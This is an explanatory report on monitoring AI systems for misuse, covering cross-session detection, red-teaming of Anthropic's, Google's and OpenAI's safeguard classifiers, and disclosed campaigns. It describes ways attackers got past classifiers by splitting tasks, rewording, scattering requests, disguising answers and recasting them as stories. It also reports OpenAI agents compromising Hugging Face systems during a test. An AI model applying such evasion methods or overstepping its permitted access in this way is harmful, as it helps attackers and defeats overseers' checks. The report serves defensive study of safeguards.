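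The false-positive rates would also be too high for a public service. One simulated stream contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a false-positive rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless conversations.

Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, knowing fully how it worked. They found that varying the wording could spread one task's requests over several clusters, so the final version compares each request with a group of related clusters. The monitor also flagged other kinds of attack more often as related attempts accumulated, because attackers reused variants of the same text under different accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

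Better monitoring of single conversations would also help when individual parts show some sign of harm. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations. Set to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages in agent transcripts, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that read the text. But those passages were harmful enough to be labeled individually, so the result does not show how well the classifier would detect parts that seem harmless until they are combined.

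### When more history hides the evidence

An operator could give a capable model everything a group of accounts has written. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this with 26 simulated attacks, each spread over 20 to 40 or so sessions, and 28 harmless cases, half of which resembled attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each case from one of three inputs. A stronger model had reworded the most suspicious sessions to get them past a judge that read one session at a time:

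| Input to the judge | Attacks caught, of 26 | Difficult harmless cases flagged, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 14 | 9 |
| The full history | 13 | 7 |
| The 50 highest-ranked messages | 19 | 3 |

The full history fitted easily within the model's input limit, but recall was no better than with separate sessions. With the full history, the judge caught 5 of the 12 attacks it had missed when reading sessions separately, but missed 6 that it had caught from a single session, apparently because so much of the rest looked like authorized work. Selecting 50 messages removed most of that harmless text.

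The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single-session judge, because the rewording targeted it. Before the rewording, it had caught all 26 attacks, so the original sessions were not harmless on their own. The sample is also small, and three false alarms in 14 cases is still a rate of 21%. Even so, the results agree with those for Llama Guard: a recognizer needs the missing context and has to find the relevant part of it.

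### When the flag arrives

Most tests count a harmful transcript as caught no matter where in it the monitor raises a flag. A flag on the last message gets full credit, even if the agent has already sent stolen data to someone else. Pramod and colleagues therefore also measured when the flag came. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, and some contain harmful tasks that a user split up within one conversation.

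Each harmful transcript has a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes with the action that achieves the overall goal. In one 72-message transcript, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag on message 1 would come before the agent had done anything harmful, and one on message 71 would come too late to prevent the harm.

The researchers tested 17 monitor setups and allowed each to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. The table shows results on split tasks for four setups that used the same model, Gemma 4:

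| What the monitor judged | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Relevant passages extracted from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The setup that flagged the most harmful transcripts had the worst timing of the four. The timing figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best threshold for each column separately, using the harmful transcripts themselves. The figures fell by about 12 percentage points on average when the thresholds were fixed in advance.

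Almost all the badly timed flags were early. The monitor that judged the whole conversation's intent often flagged the user's request just before the agent's first harmful step, so the flag came one message before the window. Counting flags up to four messages early as well timed raised the timing scores by 14 to 27 points.

If the user has a harmful goal, flagging them early does much less damage than flagging them late, so the low timing scores don't mean that the monitors let most of the harm through. But a monitor that flags users before they do anything harmful may also interrupt harmless work that starts the same way.

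With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step and so did no harm. These flags are mistakes if the monitor is meant to stop the agent from doing harm, but they may be useful if it is meant to find users with harmful goals.

AI models wrote all the agents' messages and decided where each window opened. When two models labeled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in 67.5% of them, so small differences in timing scores mean little.

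### Recording what a user has obtained

The monitors discussed so far judge whether requests or actions look suspicious. An attacker can give an innocent explanation for each request but still needs the answers. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposed keeping a record of what a user has obtained, whatever reasons the user gave.

The first experiment tested whether separate sessions help an attacker. Nine models received the parts of two harmful tasks in three ways. The models supplied at least half of what the task required in 18.7% of runs when one message contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one after another in a conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. Splitting meaningfully helped with some models but not all.

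For the Magnet detector, experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks each component as supplied or not. The system then combines the marks from all of the user's sessions. For an attack with five components, the record might develop like this:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
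| Session 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| User's record | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The user now has three of the five components, or 60%, so the system flags the user if the operator has set the threshold at 60% or lower. Harmless sessions don't add to the record or displace anything in it.

In a test with 336 scenarios, which included real ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks as harmless cases, Magnet had a recall of 75.0%. Judging each session separately gave a recall of 44.6%, and judging a user's 20 most suspicious messages together gave 72.0%. The difference between Magnet and the second method is only a few scenarios.

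Isak and Dressman report precision of 94% to 96% for all three methods, but no false-positive rates. If half of the scenarios were harmful, the false-positive rates would be about 2% for separate sessions and 4% for the other two. Part of Magnet's higher recall may therefore come from flagging more users.

A system that never deletes old marks from users' records will flag many more harmless users over time. Suppose a harmless user has a 2% chance each month of picking up any given component through ordinary work or study. If three of the five components trigger a flag, fewer than 1 in 10,000 such users would be flagged in the first month, but about half would be flagged within three years. Deleting old marks would prevent this, but an attacker could then avoid being flagged by waiting between requests.

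Magnet can recognize only the attacks that experts have listed. The test also assumed that each attacker used a single account. Isak and Dressman suggest that payment details, devices or internet addresses could link an attacker's accounts, but they did not test this.

### Harmless groups that look the same

Without those links, the operator has only the requests themselves. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied how much an operator can learn from requests in cases of model copying, in which someone collects a model's answers through many accounts and trains another model on them. The study's central limit applies to any group of accounts, though it did not test split harmful tasks.

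Suppose that a harmless group whose requests look exactly like the attackers' appears in a share *p* of ordinary weeks, independently of the other traffic. If a test raises a false alarm in at most a share *a* of ordinary weeks, then

power ≤ *a* ÷ *p*,

where *power* is the chance that the test detects a real campaign in a given week.

For example, suppose the harmless group is a class of students who appear in 20% of weeks, and the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks. Out of 1,000 ordinary weeks, 200 include the class, and the test may raise at most 10 false alarms. It can therefore flag the class in at most 10 of those 200 weeks, or 5%. Because the attackers' requests look the same, the test can't flag the attackers more than 5% of the time either. If the class appeared in only 1 week in 200, the same calculation would give 200%, which sets no limit.

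A better test would not help here, just as it would not help with dual-use questions that both kinds of asker send equally often. Attackers who forward real customers' requests come close to this situation, and Khilar concludes that it may be impossible to detect them by monitoring requests alone.

Less careful campaigns were easy to find under favorable conditions. Khilar took real chatbot traffic and added 50 accounts that sent questions from a mathematics dataset. In 17 weeks reserved for a final test, three detectors caught this campaign 86% to 100% of the time, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. Monitors that checked each account separately had caught almost nothing in earlier weeks.

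But the 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of all the accounts in the test. When the share was 2.5% or less, as it would be on any large service, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms near the intended rate. When a harmless simulated team ran a standard mathematics test through 3 or 10 accounts, one detector flagged the team in 87% to 88% of weeks, about as often as it flagged copying.

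These percentages do not apply directly to harmful tasks split across many requests. The simulated copiers sent about 1,640 requests a week, while a harmful task might need only a few dozen. Such a task would leave much less evidence, although its requests might be more distinctive than mathematics questions.

### The privacy cost of linking accounts

Information from outside the requests can help a great deal. When Khilar revealed 30% of a campaign's accounts to the detector, as payment records might, the detector found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts. This result relied on thresholds chosen in hindsight and on knowing the campaign's size. Collecting such information also affects every user, and nearly all users are harmless.

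Combining conversations can expose private facts as well as harmful goals. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) includes test cases in which no single session shows that a particular person uses a particular service, but AI models can work it out from the full history. A system that can piece together a hidden plan from scattered requests can also infer that a user is ill or plans to leave a spouse. Pramod and colleagues describe any such monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions".

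The designs differ in how much they need to store. Magnet could in principle keep only a row of marks for each user and delete the text, although a mark for a weapon component would itself be sensitive. The clustering monitor stores suspicious passages and gives them to a language model along with passages from other users' accounts.

A monitor can also wrongly link requests from different people. Suppose that 200 people at a library share an internet address, and that 1 in 20 users asks about each of the six subjects in the earlier example. Together, the 200 people will almost certainly ask about all six, so a monitor that treats the address as one person would mistake their requests for a split task. Payment details and identity documents link requests more reliably, and Brown and colleagues suggest that companies may want stronger identity checks, similar to those required of banks. These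 checks make new accounts more expensive for attackers, but they also end anonymity for people with good reasons to want it and shut out people without the right documents.

Linking all of every user's requests would be hard to justify at the error rates in these simulations. The case for linking requests is much stronger for a few subjects where one successful attack could kill many people. An operator could link only requests that a standard monitor already rates as somewhat suspicious, delete the records after a fixed period, and have a person review the evidence before closing an account. This approach would miss attackers who work slowly or whose individual requests raise no suspicion.

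## Red-teaming and records from deployed classifiers

Simulated attackers do only what their designers thought of. In *red-teaming*, authorized testers try to defeat a safeguard to measure how well it works, so the recognizer is tested against attackers who adapt to it. Deployed systems also provide records of real traffic, in which nearly all requests are harmless.

### A filter for injuries in stories

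Redwood Research, a research organization, ran an early test of this kind. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model continue fan fiction excerpts by one sentence, and trained a classifier to reject any sentence in which someone got hurt. After a rejection, the system generated new sentences until one passed. On ordinary excerpts, about 2.4% of unfiltered sentences contained an injury. The filter reduced this to about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000.

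The classifier missed only 2 of the 2,447 injurious sentences in the test, but it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. This barely reduced the quality of the stories. Raters preferred the filtered sentences 49.3% of the time, when 50% would mean no loss of quality. The system rejected whatever it could not verify, as the forum debate recommended. This worked because any harmless sentence would do, whereas a chatbot has to answer the question the user asked.

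Contractors then rewrote sentences describing injuries until the classifier let them through. One contractor succeeded every 20 minutes with a tool that suggested replacement words, but only once in three and a half hours without it. After the researchers trained the classifier on such examples, contractors took about twice as long to find each new one, but they kept finding them. The failure rate on ordinary stories did not measurably change, so a test on ordinary text would have missed the improvement. Several of the published rewrites only imply the injury. In one, a reader can infer from a line of dialogue that the narrator's brother is dead.

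### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic applied the same approach to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that learn from examples written by language models. Developers start with a *constitution*, a plain-language list of rules that names permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as purifying controlled chemicals. A model that was not trained to refuse writes requests that cover the list, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Automated steps translate, reword and disguise these texts, and a model generates further attacks. To cover a new danger, developers change the rules and generate new data.

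They train two classifiers on the result, together with ordinary harmless text. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it. After each word fragment, the second classifier estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal bypass*, a single method that works on nearly every question in a dangerous subject. About 183 took part actively, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that scored points for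 their length. The participants also found a software bug that let through up to 128 more word fragments after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic reported much lower figures for a later version that covered only chemical weapons, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing. The refusal figure came from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Red-teamers did not attack this version, but in automated tests it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. When the researchers used the improved method with the prototype's broader rules, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic. Nobody had yet shown that one system could withstand thousands of hours of attack while refusing few enough requests and using little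 enough computing to be deployed.

### Why judging requests and answers separately failed

Further testing defeated the two-classifier design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two classes of attack. One scattered a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text, so the request classifier did not flag it. The other made the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request. The answer classifier did not receive the request, although the operator already had it.

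Anthropic therefore tried an exchange classifier, which judges the request first and then judges the answer, as it is written, together with the request. The pieces of a scattered request often become recognizable once the model starts to assemble them, and a disguised answer is easier to interpret alongside the request that set up the disguise. The classifier needed no new training because Anthropic used the existing request classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the answers as well.

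That change added context, but it also sent answers to a more capable classifier, since the old answer classifier was smaller than Haiku 3.5. This increased the computation needed for classification by about 50%. The experiment can't separate the benefit of context from the benefit of computing power.

The red-teamers had eight questions. The researchers counted a serious failure when one attack obtained answers to more than five of them with at least half an unguarded model's detail. The table includes two later systems that also judge whole exchanges:

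| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Bypasses for all eight questions | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

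### How strong the red-teaming evidence is

With the exchange classifier, the rate of serious failures fell from 1 in about 53,000 queries to 1 in 113,000, but this drop could easily be chance. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the two systems' combined queries, so if both systems were equally vulnerable, it would be expected to have about 3.7 of the 15 failures. It had two, and would have two or fewer about 25% of the time (one-sided binomial test).

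The three systems that judge whole exchanges had a combined 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, so few failures would occur only about 4% of the time. This is better evidence, but the tests differed in other ways. Between the second and third tests, Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions. The calculation also treats failures as independent, although one person may find several related ones.

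The guarded models also differed, with the separate classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protecting Claude Opus 4. The researchers doubt this matters much, because the classifier largely determines how well the system resists attack. A more capable model can answer more disguised requests, which would make the exchange classifier's result more impressive, but it may also refuse more requests by itself.

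Attackers reported needing an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal bypasses against the separate classifiers. The only universal bypass found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. One case is too few to establish a typical time, and serious failures of the two-stage system took an average of only 33 hours to find.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal bypass, and they took 30 hours to find its one serious failure. But they sent it only 198,000 queries. At the separate classifiers' rate of 4 universal bypasses in 695,000 queries, that many would produce about 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time. The absence of a universal bypass is therefore weak evidence that the final system is better than the separate classifiers.

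According to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paid participants found no universal bypass for the system with two exchange classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the program found one with substantial effort and automated tools. The same kind of program later tested the final system, so its favorable result may partly reflect who the testers were.

### What the refusal rate measures

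Anthropic ran the final system on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries from the original system's 0.38%, but the original figure was for a different set of rules, a different model and a much smaller sample. The researchers' own version of the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of queries in production traffic. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The reduction in computing is much clearer, as the final system needs less than a twentieth of what the separate classifiers needed.

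The flag rate also includes correct flags. At a rate of 0.05%, the system flags 500 of a million exchanges. If 100 of the million are harmful and the system catches 90, then 410 flags are false alarms and 18% of flags are correct. If it catches only 10, then 490 are false alarms and 2% are correct. The operator would record 500 flags in both cases, and so can't infer recall from a low flag rate.

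### Cheap first stages and probes

A *cascade* saves computing by sending only some exchanges to the expensive classifier:

cost = cost of first stage + (share passed on × cost of second stage)

In the system with two exchange classifiers, the first is about a third the size of the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the system uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. The final system uses a probe as its first stage, which needs almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. Its total is therefore about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the two-classifier system's.

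The first stage can flag many harmless exchanges without disrupting users, because a flag only leads to a closer check. A miss is more serious, because the second stage never receives the exchange. An attacker who can reliably get past the first stage, which uses less compute, therefore doesn't have to get past the second. If the first stage passes on 95% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the two stages together catch about 90%.

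The probe calculates a weighted sum of the main model's activations at each word fragment, averages the results over neighboring fragments and turns the average into a harm score. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or about 20,000 times as many.

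Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared paragraph. The researchers instead gave each position in the text a weight that depends on its current score:

weight of a position = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all positions)

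If three positions have scores of −3, −3 and 2, their weights are about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. Training then concentrates on the position where the probe detects harm, so the probe can score the harmless paragraph as harmless. A confident false alarm also gets a large weight, so training reduces such errors.

The researchers compared recognizers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, each set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. Averaging their scores worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the best weights for the average on the same exchanges they used to report the result, so the gain may be somewhat overstated, but equal weights did nearly as well.

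In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes on requests about biological weapons. Simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer produced a classifier slightly better than a separate one that used 25% as much compute as the main model. The retrained version did worse on data like its training examples but better on unfamiliar attacks, perhaps because it drew on the larger model's abilities.

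Nobody in those tests was attacking the probes. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity will be harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could be easier to defeat under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is already manipulating. Red-teaming of the final system is some evidence that the combination of probe and classifier works, but it does not show how well the probe would work without the classifier.

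### Probes for Google's Gemini

Google has also deployed probes, and its published tests are more informative about misses because they also report false alarms. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are harder to detect than requests about weapons of mass destruction because they resemble requests from defenders and ordinary programmers.

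Probes that the researchers had trained on short texts failed on very long ones. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole text, so one harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of words of code barely changes the result. Taking the highest score solves that problem but causes another, since a long text gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. One version that used the highest scores caught every attack hidden in a long text but flagged 82% of the harmless long texts. The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests takes weighted averages over ten neighboring word fragments and uses the highest of those. They compared it with a simple probe and with general models that received the request and a detection prompt:

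| Recognizer | Harmless coding requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
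| Simple probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

The last column is close to a direct count of reversals. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story, and an automated grader confirmed that the rewritten request produced a harmful answer. The miss rates range from about 21% to 48%, at false-positive rates of roughly 0.2% to 1% on ordinary coding requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more attacks than the smaller Flash model, which suggests that its misses came more from a stricter standard for what counts as an attack than from a lack of ability. These recognizers judged only requests, so checking the answers might have caught some of the missed attacks.

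Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and sends the remaining requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it sent about 8% of requests to Flash, the cascade had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, presumably by sending Flash fewer requests. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, which suits a public service but can hide a high miss rate. The researchers say their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

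### Recall in OpenAI's system cards

AI companies publish a *system card* describing a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 includes the recall of the company's misuse monitors. A fast classifier first identifies messages about biology or cybersecurity. For those messages, a language model trained to apply OpenAI's rules determines whether to block the reply. For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, classifiers that use the main model's activations can also pause an answer while another check runs.

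| Subject | Recall on requests | Recall on answers | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the figures come from the same conversations, and a flag on either the request or the answer counts as a catch, they show how much the two checks overlap. If their errors were independent, the two checks together would catch about 98.7% of the biology cases and 94.9% of the cybersecurity cases. The actual combined rates are lower, and in cybersecurity, checking the requests adds less than one percentage point to checking the answers. The monitor seems to miss the same conversations in both checks, so a second check with similar rules and abilities adds little.

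The card gives no false-positive rates with these figures, so outsiders can't tell how strictly OpenAI had set the monitor. The test cases were also deliberately difficult. They included borderline examples from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators had found, and synthetic examples of behavior that had not appeared in traffic. Recall could be higher on everyday misuse and much lower on methods that neither the investigators nor the test writers had thought of.

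Attackers with good information did better than one might expect from the recall figures. The UK AI Security Institute found universal bypasses for the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing before the launch, often within hours. The bypasses appeared to leave the model's abilities intact, so the loss of capability that can come from disguising a request offered little extra protection. The testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including access to the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and immediate feedback on its verdicts. OpenAI worked to block each reported method before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

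OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an outside test that measured both missed harmful requests and refused harmless ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, used the BioTIER questions to test the model with its safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. The share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Recall minus the false-positive rate rose from about 0.65 to 0.78, so the safeguards became both stricter and better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The figures combine the model's own refusals with the filters' blocks, so it is unclear which improved.

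Four private organizations tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ways to get the model's help with exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI says it has added protections against them. In the model's card, OpenAI also acknowledges the risk that users will split a harmful task into parts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, partly in response, monitors now take in more context for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk than for others. This limits the loss of privacy from stateful monitoring, but an attacker who has not yet raised suspicion gets only the ordinary monitoring.

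### Disclosed campaigns and undetected misuse

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations and had broken into a few. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. Investigators had to link activity across sessions because a single task could pass for routine security work. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, though the model sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

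The case shows that linking sessions can expose a campaign, but the attackers had already entered some of their targets by the time this one was detected.

According to a later disclosure, OpenAI's agents compromised systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI tested its production safeguards afterward and believes they would have prevented the incident, according to *Path to Astra*. Such a test helps confirm that a known gap in the safeguards is closed, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop the next incident, because the testers already know what the harmful activity looked like.

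Disclosures can't show how often monitors fail, because they leave out misuse that nobody detected. A company that reports 10 campaigns in a year may have caught half of 20 or a tenth of 100. If it reports 20 the next year, attacks may have doubled, or the monitors may have improved while attacks stayed the same. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and may prefer the ones they stopped.

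An operator can learn more by comparing two ways of finding misuse. Suppose the monitor finds 40 malicious accounts and reports from victims identify 20, of which 10 are also on the monitor's list. The monitor caught half of the accounts that victims reported. If it catches the same share of all malicious accounts, there are about 80 in total:

estimated total = (found by monitor × found by victims) ÷ found by both = (40 × 20) ÷ 10 = 80

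Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch. The method works only if the two ways of finding misuse are independent. A clumsy attacker is more likely both to trigger the monitor and to alert a victim, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Someone who quietly collects information about a weapon may not trigger the monitor and has no victim yet to report it, so they may be on neither list.
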